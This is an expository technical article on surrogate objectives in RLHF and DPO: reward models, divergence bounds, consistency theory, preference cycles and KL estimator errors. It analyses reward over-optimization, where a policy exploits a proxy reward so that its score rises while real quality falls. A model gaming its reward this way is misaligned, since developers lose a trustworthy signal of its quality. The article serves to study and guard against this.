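# Surrogate objectives with proven bounds in alignment training, and what happens when their assumptions fail

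## What a surrogate objective is and what a bound on it can promise

A surrogate objective is a quantity that a training procedure optimizes in place of the target objective, the quantity its designers care about. Such substitutions are common in machine learning. For example, a spam filter should make few mistakes, but the number of mistakes changes in jumps as the filter's parameters change, so it has no useful gradient, and engineers minimize a smooth loss instead. In the best case, a theorem justifies the substitution by proving an inequality or an equivalence that ties a good value of the surrogate to a good value of the target.

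Alignment training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant that behaves as people want, relies on surrogates more heavily. Its target is roughly how good the model's responses really are, which nobody can write as a formula. Researchers have proved many results that connect particular surrogates with this target, each under certain conditions. A designer who relies on one of these results needs to know what it guarantees when its conditions hold, and whether they hold.

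### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Most of these results concern reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides into three steps. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on examples of instructions and good answers. Second, they collect preference data by having annotators mark the better of two responses to the same prompt, and fit a reward model to those choices. Third, a reinforcement learning algorithm samples responses from the language model, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), the template for much later work, used about 10,000 instruction examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the second and 31,000 prompts for the third.

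The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. To fit it, developers need an assumption about how such numbers produce choices. Almost everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response depends only on a difference between two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

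A reward difference of 1 means that annotators choose the higher-reward response 73% of the time, and a difference of 3 means 95%. Developers pick the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so developers cannot learn the absolute level of the reward from the data.

The language model in the last step is the policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$: a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Left to maximize the learned reward $\hat r$ without restraint, it drifts toward strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is normally the model as it stood before this step:

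$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty to a reference policy in 2026. The problem has an exact solution, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) includes among the field's basic results. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(\hat r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. The rescaling requires a sum over every possible response, which no one can compute for real text, so in practice reinforcement learning approximates the solution.

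The true reward $r^*$ is the score that would capture what the designers want. The target objective $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r^*(x,y)]$ is the expected true reward, also averaged over prompts. Training optimizes a different quantity, which results from several substitutions. Paid annotators' choices replace users' wishes, a learned scalar replaces those choices, and a penalized average of that scalar replaces its plain average. Raheja and Pochhi identify two of the resulting approximations as sources of error. One reduces pairwise choices to a single number per response, and the other uses a reward model fitted to finite data to score responses outside that data.

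The second of these produces over-optimization, the characteristic failure of RLHF, in which the learned reward keeps rising during training while the real quality of the responses peaks and then falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model does worse on fresh examples of the same task, whereas an over-optimized policy scores higher on fresh prompts, but the score no longer tracks quality. The learned reward is a proxy, accurate at best where developers had data to check it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) accordingly defines a proxy by its correlation with the true reward on the behavior of a base policy.

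### Three measures of how far a policy has moved

If the proxy is accurate on the reference policy's responses, its accuracy on the new policy's responses depends on how far the new policy has moved from the reference. The usual measures of that distance each average a different function of the density ratio $w(y) = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. A ratio of 1 means the response is as likely as before, and a ratio of 500 means it is 500 times as likely.

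An example with only two responses shows the differences. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.999 and 0.001, and the new policy gives each 0.5.

| Divergence | Formula | Value in the two-response case |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\lvert w-1 \rvert\big]$ | 0.499 |
| KL | $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log w]$ | 2.76 nats |
| Chi-squared | $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[w]-1$ | 249 |

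Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of responses, and it never exceeds 1. KL and chi-squared have no upper limit. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, while chi-squared grows with the ratio itself. Suppose the reference probability of the rare response were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, with the new policy still at one half. KL would rise from 2.8 to 6.2 nats, while chi-squared would rise a thousandfold, to about 250,000. KL never exceeds chi-squared, but a modest KL puts no limit on chi-squared.

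Large ratios are easy to reach in language models because the ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. A policy that makes each token of a 500-token response 1% more likely makes the whole response about 145 times as likely. KL uses the average log ratio under the new policy, while chi-squared uses the average ratio, so this response contributes about 5 to the first average and 145 to the second, each weighted by the response's probability under the new policy.

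*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) includes a factor of 1/2 in its definition of the chi-squared divergence. Many theorems use the coverage coefficient $C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[w]$, which is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence in the table and is about 250 in the two-response case.

### Carrying a reward error from one policy to another

Most guarantees for RLHF contain the same short argument. Let $e(y) = \hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)$ be the reward model's error, and let $\varepsilon$ be its root-mean-square size on the reference policy's responses, so that $\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^2]$. Developers can hope to make $\varepsilon$ small because annotators compared responses that the reference policy produced. After training, however, the error that matters is the error on the new policy's responses.

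The density ratio converts an average under one policy into an average under the other:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\lvert e \rvert\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[w\,\lvert e \rvert\big].$$

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product by the root-mean-square sizes of its two factors:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[w\,\lvert e \rvert\big] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^2]}.$$

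Averaging $w^2$ under the reference policy is the same as averaging $w$ under the new one, which gives $1+\chi^2$. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\lvert e \rvert\big] \le \varepsilon\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

Huang and colleagues prove a version of this for differences between the rewards of two responses, because preference data identify only differences.

In the two-response case, suppose the reward model is exactly right about the common response and overrates the rare one by 10. Under the reference policy, the root-mean-square error is $\sqrt{0.001 \times 100} \approx 0.32$ and the mean error is 0.01, so the model looks excellent. Under the new policy, the mean error is 5. The bound gives $0.316 \times \sqrt{250.25} \approx 5.0$, which is almost exact in this case. The KL divergence of 2.8 nats does not by itself indicate an error this large. Turning it into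 a guarantee requires knowing how large the rare errors get, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) finds that whether a guarantee is possible depends on the tails of the error distribution.

The bound is nearly exact here because the error is concentrated where the density ratio is high, and Cauchy-Schwarz becomes an equality when the two factors are proportional. If the same root-mean-square error were on the common response instead, the mean error under the new policy would drop to 0.16, but the bound would stay at 5.0 because neither of the quantities it depends on would change. The bound describes the worst arrangement of errors that fits the given $\varepsilon$. How pessimistic it is depends on the optimizer. One that searches for high predicted reward will tend to find responses that the reward model overrates.

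A better training method cannot avoid the square root in general. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies algorithms that may sample from a reference policy and query an imperfect reward model. For any such algorithm, and any coverage level $C$ of at least 16 that some policy can reach, it constructs a true reward and a reward model with error $\varepsilon$ on which the algorithm falls short of a comparison policy with coverage at most $C$ by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. At the coverage and error of the two-response case, this lower bound would be about 1.25. The shortfall may be smaller with real reward models, but $C$ and $\varepsilon$ alone are not enough to establish that.

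### Four kinds of guarantee

The inequality just derived is a uniform bound, meaning that it holds for every policy, no matter how the policy was found. A bug in the training code therefore cannot falsify it. But it does not guarantee that its right-hand side is small, or that training will find a policy for which it is. The bound is tightest at the reference policy, where chi-squared is zero but nothing has improved.

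A regret bound concerns the output of a particular algorithm and compares it with some other policy $\pi^*$, the comparator. It limits $J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that training returns. One route to such a bound applies the Cauchy-Schwarz argument twice, once to the comparator and once to $\hat\pi$, and the result then depends on the coverage of both. Huang and colleagues remove the second dependence for an algorithm that penalizes chi-squared divergence. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and with a suitably tuned penalty,

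$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim V_{\max}\, e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(\lvert\Pi\rvert/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of preference pairs, $R_{\max}$ is the maximum true reward, $V_{\max}$ limits the reward differences that the trained policies can imply, $\lvert\Pi\rvert$ is the number of policies under consideration, and $\lesssim$ omits a constant factor.

A regret bound does not guarantee that $\hat\pi$ is good in absolute terms. If every comparator with decent coverage is mediocre, $\hat\pi$ can be mediocre too without violating the theorem. Excellent responses that the reference policy almost never produces do not strengthen the guarantee, because a policy that always gives them has a very large $C^{\pi^*}$. If such a response has reference probability $1/(2n)$, the coverage coefficient is $2n$. This cancels the $n$ under the root, so the bound does not shrink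 as $n$ grows if the probability keeps falling as $1/(2n)$.

Consistency comes from the theory of classification, where researchers have asked for decades what a surrogate loss guarantees. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) explains it through excess error, which is how far a loss is above its best attainable value. A surrogate is consistent if driving its excess error to zero also drives the target's excess error to zero. Because this guarantee holds only in the limit, it does not cover a model that training has brought only near the minimum, or a loss estimated from a finite sample.

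The classical definition also lets the learner choose any function, but real model classes are smaller. Zhong cites experiments in which losses that are consistent only for a restricted model class clearly outperformed one that is consistent in the classical sense.

Some consistency results include a rate. *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions* (2016) describes functions that convert excess surrogate error into a limit on excess target error, and notes that no such function exists if even one minimizer of the surrogate fails to minimize the target. Zhong proves analogous bounds for restricted model classes and finds that, for smooth losses in binary classification, the limit shrinks only as the square root of the surrogate error, so training has to cut the surrogate error a hundredfold to cut the limit tenfold. These bounds also include the minimizability gap, which measures how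 far the best model in the class falls short of the best prediction chosen separately for each input. More training does not remove this gap.

An equality of optima is a claim that two objectives have the same solution. The best-known example in alignment is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on preference pairs without a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that, under mild assumptions, the scaled logarithm of the density ratio, $\beta \log w$, can represent every class of equivalent rewards in the Bradley-Terry model. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) states that, for the resulting policy to equal the one from RLHF, the reward models and the policies must be able to express the same set of rewards, and the policy class must contain the optimum.

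The two objectives can have the same optimum and still rank every other policy differently. The shared optimum therefore can't be used to predict the result of a training run that stops before reaching it, as all runs do. Raheja and Pochhi make this point about DPO's implicit KL constraint, which holds at the optimum but does not restrain the policy before then. The shared optimum also depends on the learned reward rather than the true one, so if the learned reward is wrong, DPO and RLHF share a bad optimum.

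### How a proven bound can fail to protect

Proofs of this sort are rarely wrong, but a designer who relies on a correct theorem can still get a bad model if a premise is false, the bound is vacuous at realistic values, or the training run optimizes something other than the quantity in the theorem.

The most familiar problem is a false premise. The Bradley-Terry model rules out cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but Raheja and Pochhi list such cycles among its known violations, along with disagreement between annotators. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that when an implicit condition for the two methods to share an optimum fails, some policy has a lower DPO loss than the RLHF optimum, so the methods have different solutions.

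Other premises are hard to check even when they look like measurements. The Cauchy-Schwarz bound assumes almost nothing about the policies, but it requires a value for $\varepsilon$. In the two-response case, an evaluator who samples 500 responses from the reference policy has a 61% chance of never drawing the rare one. If that happens, the measured error is zero, so the bound computed from it is also zero, whatever the new policy does.

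A bound is vacuous if it permits every outcome that was already possible. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that no error can exceed 1. With a coverage coefficient of 250, the Cauchy-Schwarz bound is vacuous unless $\varepsilon$ is below 0.063, and it guarantees a mean error of at most 0.1 only if $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.0063. The bound through KL is worse, because Pinsker's inequality limits total variation to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which is 1.17 in the two-response case, and total variation can never exceed 1. The regret bound above has a factor of $e^{2R_{\max}}$, which is about 22,000 for rewards that range up to 5. Offsetting that factor alone takes about 485 million preference pairs.

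Learning theory has long had this problem. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) notes that standard bounds on the performance of deep networks on new data often predict error rates above 100%. The paper's own bound for GPT-2 Small, an early language model, depends heavily on sample size. A random guess at the next token has a loss of 15.6 bits. The bound is 20.1 bits with 32,000 calibration samples, which is worse than guessing, and 14.8 bits with 200,000, which is slightly better.

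Tightening a bound can result in a theorem about a different model from the original. Several informative bounds for large networks apply only to compressed or otherwise altered versions of them, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) objects that it remains unclear whether these bounds describe the original networks.

In RLHF, the mismatch is often hidden in the code for the KL penalty. Computing the exact KL between two language models is infeasible, so programs estimate it from sampled responses. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that an estimate can be right on average and still move the policy in the wrong direction. Changing the policy's parameters changes both the value computed on each sample and the probability of drawing that sample, so the correct gradient has two terms. Code that adds the estimate directly to the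 training loss keeps only the first. For the simplest estimator, the plain log-ratio, that term averages exactly zero, so the penalty has no average effect on the policy's updates, whatever coefficient engineers choose.

GRPO, a widely used algorithm for training reasoning models, adds a different estimator to the loss, with density ratio terms that reduce its variance. For a fixed beginning of a response, the average gradient of this estimator is the gradient of the KL divergence with the two policies swapped, rather than the gradient of the intended penalty. A theorem about the original KL-penalized objective therefore does not cover training with this loss.

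Shah and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with each arrangement. Putting the log-ratio in the loss made training unstable at several penalty strengths, and putting the variance-reduced estimator in the reward led to collapse. GRPO's arrangement trained stably despite its biased gradient. Putting the log-ratio in the reward, the only arrangement of the four with an unbiased gradient, gave better results on both mathematics and science questions outside the training domain.

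Even that arrangement is correct only while the samples come from the current policy. Many systems save time by reusing samples from a slightly older copy, which makes the gradient biased in all four arrangements. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds that GRPO is missing a weight on each sampled token to correct for its having come from the older policy, and derives a version of the penalty that includes this weight.

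## The logistic loss as a stand-in for ranking errors

A reward model should give the better of two responses the higher score. Its ranking error is the share of comparisons in which it scores the rejected response higher. This share has no useful gradient, so developers minimize the logistic loss instead, which is the negative log-probability of the recorded choices under the Bradley-Terry model. If $z$ is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one, a single comparison costs

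$$\Phi(z) = \log(1+e^{-z}).$$

The logistic loss is 0.69 for a tie, 0.05 for a correct lead of 3 and 3.05 for a wrong lead of 3. DPO trains on the same loss, with $\beta \log w$ as the score.

### The consistency bound and the minimizability gap

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, connect the two losses with a consistency bound. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the class of scoring functions that the model can represent, $R(h)$ the ranking error of a function $h$, and $R_\Phi(h)$ its average logistic loss. Stars mark the lowest values in the class. The bound has the form

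$$R(h) - R^*(\mathcal{H}) + M(\mathcal{H}) \;\le\; \Gamma\big(R_\Phi(h) - R_\Phi^*(\mathcal{H}) + M_\Phi(\mathcal{H})\big),$$

where $\Gamma$ is a non-decreasing concave function with $\Gamma(0)=0$. The terms $M$ and $M_\Phi$ are the minimizability gaps of the two losses. For the logistic loss,

$$M_\Phi(\mathcal{H}) = \inf_{h}\, \mathbb{E}\big[C_\Phi(h)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\inf_{h}\, C_\Phi(h)\big],$$

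where $C_\Phi(h)$ is the expected loss on one pair of responses, averaged over annotators' choices. The gap is positive when the class can fit every pair separately but not all of them together.

Suppose annotators prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\eta$. The expected logistic loss on this pair is lowest when the score difference equals the log-odds $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds equal $r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,y')$, so a single function, the true reward $r^*$, minimizes the expected loss on every pair. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains $r^*$ (the realizability assumption), the two terms are equal and the gap is zero.

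With both premises in place, a standard argument gives an explicit $\Gamma$. If $h$ misranks a pair with $\eta > 1/2$, its excess ranking error there is $2\eta-1$. Its logistic loss on the pair is at least that of a tie, which exceeds the minimum by at least $(2\eta-1)^2/2$. Averaging over pairs yields

$$R(h) - R(r^*) \le \sqrt{2\,\big(R_\Phi(h) - R_\Phi(r^*)\big)}.$$

A reward model whose loss is 0.02 nats above that of the true reward could therefore have a ranking error up to 20 percentage points above the minimum. To guarantee a ranking error within 5 points of the minimum, the model's loss must be within 0.00125 nats of the true reward's. Developers can estimate the model's loss, $R_\Phi(h)$, on held-out data, but not the true reward's loss, $R_\Phi(r^*)$, which depends on how noisy the annotators are.

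### When the bound is vacuous for neural networks

Mohri and Zhong also consider a $\Gamma$ that must work for every distribution of preferences. They prove that any such $\Gamma$ is vacuous, with $\Gamma(t) \ge 1$ for all $t$, if the class of scoring functions meets three conditions. The class must contain the function that scores everything zero, and must be able to rank any given pair either way. It must also be "equicontinuous" in a non-standard sense, meaning that for any $\epsilon > 0$, there is a pair of responses whose scores differ by less than $\epsilon$ under every function in the class.

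The proof uses one such pair, in which all annotators prefer the second response. No function in the class can separate the two responses by more than $\epsilon$, so even the lowest achievable logistic loss is close to $\log 2$. The zero function's loss is within about $\epsilon/2$ of that minimum, but its ranking error is 1 because it scores the responses equally and the paper's convention breaks ties in favor of the first.

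It is doubtful that language models satisfy the equicontinuity premise. Mohri and Zhong argue that they do because they are continuous and give near-synonyms similar scores. But the premise constrains every function in the class, including those with enormous weights, and a model that can multiply its scores by any factor can widen any nonzero difference. A limited context length also leaves only finitely many pairs of texts. If the class can rank each pair either way, the largest attainable difference for each pair is above zero, and so is the smallest of these finitely many values. *Mind the Gap* itself proves consistency for finitely many pairs with unanimous preferences when the model can scale its outputs freely.

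The proof still matters in practice when regularization or short training keeps the score difference on some pair below $\epsilon$. No bound that covers all distributions can then rule out complete misranking until the excess loss is below about $\epsilon/2$. This is consistent with the square-root bound above, which assumes the true reward is in the class. Under that assumption, the true reward would differ by less than $\epsilon$ on this pair, so annotators would be almost evenly split and misranking the pair would barely increase disagreement with them.

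The paper's remedy is to add a margin $\gamma$, replacing $\Phi(z)$ with $\Phi(z-\gamma)$. This keeps the loss high until the chosen response leads by about $\gamma$. A fixed margin would push apart responses that mean the same thing, so the paper proposes structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO), a loss whose margin is proportional to a distance between the two responses, such as one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

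For a fixed margin, the new bound divides the excess loss by $\Phi(-\gamma)$ and adds an approximation gap, which compares the best attainable margin loss with the best attainable ranking error. This gap is close to 1 on the pair from the negative theorem, so the bound is vacuous again. The gap is also large when annotators disagree. If they prefer one response in every pair with probability 0.7, a model that ranks every pair wrongly has an excess error of 0.4, while the gap is 0.54 at a margin of 1 and 0.35 at a margin of 10, even for a model class that can represent any scores.

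Mohri and Zhong compared SA-DPO with DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO with a fixed margin and no reference policy. They used each method to fine-tune Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated responses. Averaged over five runs, SA-DPO models ranked test pairs correctly more often than those trained with the other two methods.

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| More distinct half | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
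| More similar half | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |

With Qwen2.5-7B on another dataset, SA-DPO's gains over DPO were about 2 points, and an automated judge preferred its responses to DPO's 58.5% of the time.

The experiment meant to isolate the mechanism is less convincing. On 100 pairs of near-identical responses, DPO's training loss stalled at 0.17 while SA-DPO's fell to 0.003, which the paper attributes to SA-DPO relaxing its margin. But DPO has no margin to relax, and SA-DPO's margin is close to zero on near-identical responses, so the two losses are almost the same. SA-DPO also ended with a larger score difference between the paired responses, 6.3 against 1.7, although it was designed to avoid forcing such differences. Something else in the training setup probably caused the result.

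### A cycle that no reward can represent

A margin cannot help when the preferences have no consistent order. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.7, and compare the three pairs equally often. No rewards can reproduce these preferences, because the three reward differences would all have to be positive, but they always add up to zero.

The logistic loss reaches its minimum, 0.693 per comparison, when all three rewards are equal. Choosing the best score difference separately for each pair would lower it to 0.611, so the minimizability gap is 0.082. With ties broken at random, equal rewards have a ranking error of 50%. The strict ranking A, B, C is wrong on 30% of comparisons between A and B, 30% between B and C, and 70% between A and C, an average of 43%. Minimizing the logistic loss exactly therefore gives a higher ranking error than the strict ranking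 does, and more data won't change that.

These solutions have nearly the same loss. Rewards of 0.01, 0 and −0.01 for A, B and C give a loss only 0.000025 higher than a tie and have the 43% error rate. The reverse order gives the same loss but has a 57% error rate. In a finite sample, chance determines which order the fitted rewards take.

Such cycles can arise even when every individual is consistent. Suppose three annotators rank three responses A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, when individuals have strict rankings, a reward model can reproduce the majority's preferences if and only if those majority preferences contain no cycle.

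### What the fitted reward means when the model is false

Developers can fit a Bradley-Terry model to any comparisons, even if annotators' choices don't follow that model. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that minimizing the logistic loss is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence between annotators' actual choice probabilities and the model's, averaged over pairs according to how often each appears in the data. The fitted reward therefore gives the closest Bradley-Terry approximation to the comparisons developers collected. A different mix of pairs can produce a different reward, even if the annotators and their preferences stay the same.

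In the cycle example, if nobody compares C with A, the rewards can fit the other two pairs perfectly. A's reward is 0.85 above B's, B's is 0.85 above C's, and the minimizability gap on these data is zero. The rewards then predict that annotators prefer A to C 84% of the time, when they actually prefer C 70% of the time. Held-out data containing only those two pairs would not reveal the error.

Developers can also make the Bradley-Terry model true by design. Pukdee and colleagues show that it holds whenever the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two distributions, such as a strong model and a weak one. The reward is then the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probabilities under the two distributions. In this example, it measures how much more likely the strong model is to produce the response than the weak one, which reflects habits of style as well as quality.

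### Evidence from preference data

The largest recent test uses Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analyzed 1.8 million votes and found that votes between closely related models are more lopsided than the Bradley-Terry model predicts. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. For versions of the same model, the actual log-odds were 1.37 times the predicted ones, enough to turn a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%. The factor was 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab.

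This failure affects the model's predicted odds more than its ranking. Correcting for it hardly changed the leaderboard, and models flexible enough to represent cycles predicted new votes almost no better. Arena votes compare whole models across many prompts, whereas a reward model scores individual responses to a given prompt. But many preference datasets compare two samples from the same policy, which are closely related, so Bakshi and colleagues suggest that the same distortion may affect reward models. In human comparisons of summaries, they found a factor of 1.17 for such pairs, but the effect did not appear in the training split alone.

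Finding few cycles is weak evidence that there are none. The usual tests assume transitivity and look for violations, so they rarely reject it when the sample is small. The test in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead accepts transitivity only when the data support it. Its simulations use 100 to 900 comparisons per pair, far more than the one or few that preference datasets usually record.

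*Ranking Unraveled* (2024), an older analysis of Arena votes, looked at triples in which model A won most of its votes against B, and B won most of its votes against C. The Bradley-Terry ranking kept this order in 77% of them. The other 23% are not necessarily cycles, in which C also beats A, since a narrow majority can arise by chance and a fitted ranking can contradict a majority even without a cycle.

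Much of the experimental work on cyclic preferences uses artificial data. For example, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* uses datasets of 216 to 363 items to test a model that can represent cycles. These datasets create cycles by switching criteria between comparisons, so that A beats B on honesty and B beats C on helpfulness. Success on them shows that the model can learn cycles, but not how common cycles are among real annotators.

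Disagreement is easier to document. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, reports that purely human annotation reached 81% agreement in objective cases and 76% in subjective ones. The developers treat the Bradley-Terry model as a smooth approximation to partly cyclic data, and they correct or down-weight labels in cycles when those labels contradict a trusted reward model. This makes the data more consistent, but the cleaned data cannot show whether people's preferences were transitive.

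AI systems now label much preference data, and their choices also violate the Bradley-Terry model. The model implies that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as the higher of those two win rates. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested this on several language models and datasets and rejected it in nearly all cases. A violation rules out a single reward with independent noise, even if the preferences don't form a cycle.

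### Users with different preferences

The Bradley-Terry model can fail for a population even when it holds for every user, because an average of logistic functions is generally not a logistic function of one reward difference. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) work out how much average utility can be lost as a result. They assume that each user gives every response a utility $u$ between 0 and 1 and prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(y)-u(y')))$, where $\kappa$ measures how decisive users are. They consider one prompt at a time, let the policy be any distribution over responses, and state their main results for unlimited data. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio, over populations and reference policies, of the best average utility attainable within a given KL divergence of the reference policy to the average utility that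 the method achieves. A distortion of 1 means that the method always achieves the best attainable utility.

If each user supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}},$$

which is about 2.5 for $\kappa = 5$, when users pick a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99.3% of cases. The reason is that votes record strong preferences poorly. Suppose 9.2% of users value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and everything else at 0.04. A then wins half of its comparisons against every alternative, as do all the others, so the votes do not single it out. Its average utility is 0.092, against 0.036 for each alternative. Collecting more single comparisons does not help. Raheja and Pochhi cite a related result that pairwise preferences cannot identify hidden types of annotators,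 and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other allowed policy, achieves this optimal distortion. RLHF does worse, with a distortion of at most the square of the expression above, which is 6.4 for $\kappa=5$, if there is no KL limit. Adding a limit can make the distortion grow exponentially in $\kappa$.

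The exponential case requires comparison data that differ greatly from the reference policy's output. For example, let $\kappa=5$, and suppose 97% of users value A at 0.2, B at 0 and C at 1, while the other 3% value B at 1 and A and C at 0. A's average utility is 0.19 and B's is 0.03, and users prefer A to B 71% of the time. But if C appears in the data 200 times as often as A or B, the fitted rewards depend mostly on comparisons with C, where B wins 3.6% of the time and A wins 3.2%, so B gets a slightly higher reward than A. If the reference policy splits its probability between A and B and practically never produces C, RLHF can move almost all the probability to B within a KL limit of $\log 2$. Users then get about a sixth of the attainable utility.

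How far RLHF's policy falls short of the best policy depends on how rare C is under the reference policy. RLHF puts 99% of its probability on B only if the reference probability of C is around $10^{-130}$ or less. If C is more likely than that, its much higher reward leads RLHF to put some probability on C, which users like. When the reference probability of C is one in a million, the best policy is only about 1.25 times as good as RLHF's.

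Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the comparison data come from the reference policy itself. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues answered this in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) for RLHF with reward clipping, which limits the learned rewards to a fixed range. Let $B$ be an upper bound on the log density ratio between the distribution of the comparison data and the reference policy. In a representative range of KL penalties, the distortion is of order $\kappa B$, up to logarithmic factors. When the two distributions match, it is of order $\kappa$, which is optimal up to a constant. On this account, the exponential distortion comes from mismatched data rather than from disagreement between users.

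Developers can meet the matching premise by sampling both responses in every pair from the reference policy. Data collected from other models can violate it badly. If each token of a 500-token response is on average 22% more likely under the other model, the log density ratio for the whole response is about 100. For $\kappa=5$, a distortion of order $\kappa B$ would then be in the hundreds, so a policy could satisfy the guarantee while achieving less than 1% of the attainable utility.

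## Improvement bounds for policy updates on old samples

Reinforcement learning systems often reuse responses from a slightly older copy of the policy, usually by taking several gradient steps on each batch. The surrogate objective then estimates, from the older policy's responses, how much the new policy improves on the older one. A family of theorems bounds the error of this estimate.

These theorems are about the reward $R$ used in training, such as a reward model's score or the output of a program that checks answers, which may differ from the true reward. $R$ lies between 0 and 1, and $J_R(\pi)$ is its expected value under the policy $\pi$.

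### The performance difference identity

Let $\mu$ be the older policy that generated the responses and $\pi$ the new one. The context $c_t$ consists of the prompt and the first $t-1$ tokens of the response. The advantage of the next token $y_t$ is the change it makes to the expected reward if $\mu$ writes the rest:

$$A_t(c_t,y_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[R \mid c_t,y_t] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[R \mid c_t].$$

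Along a complete response, each advantage starts from the expectation at which the previous one ended. The advantages therefore add up to the reward of the response minus the reward that $\mu$ earns on average for that prompt. Averaging this sum over responses from $\pi$ gives the performance difference identity, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002:

$$J_R(\pi) - J_R(\mu) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{c_t \sim \pi}\big[g_t(c_t)\big], \qquad g_t(c) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c)}\big[A_t(c,y)\big].$$

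The identity is exact, but it needs contexts that the new policy would produce, and the available samples contain only the old policy's. The surrogate uses those instead:

$$L(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{c_t \sim \mu}\big[g_t(c_t)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[R \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\rho_t - 1)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid c_t)}{\mu(y_t \mid c_t)}.$$

The second form needs only the old responses, their rewards and the two policies' token probabilities. At $\pi=\mu$, the surrogate has the same value and gradient as the true gain. Further away it is inaccurate, because changing an early token also changes the contexts of later tokens, and the surrogate does not include this effect.

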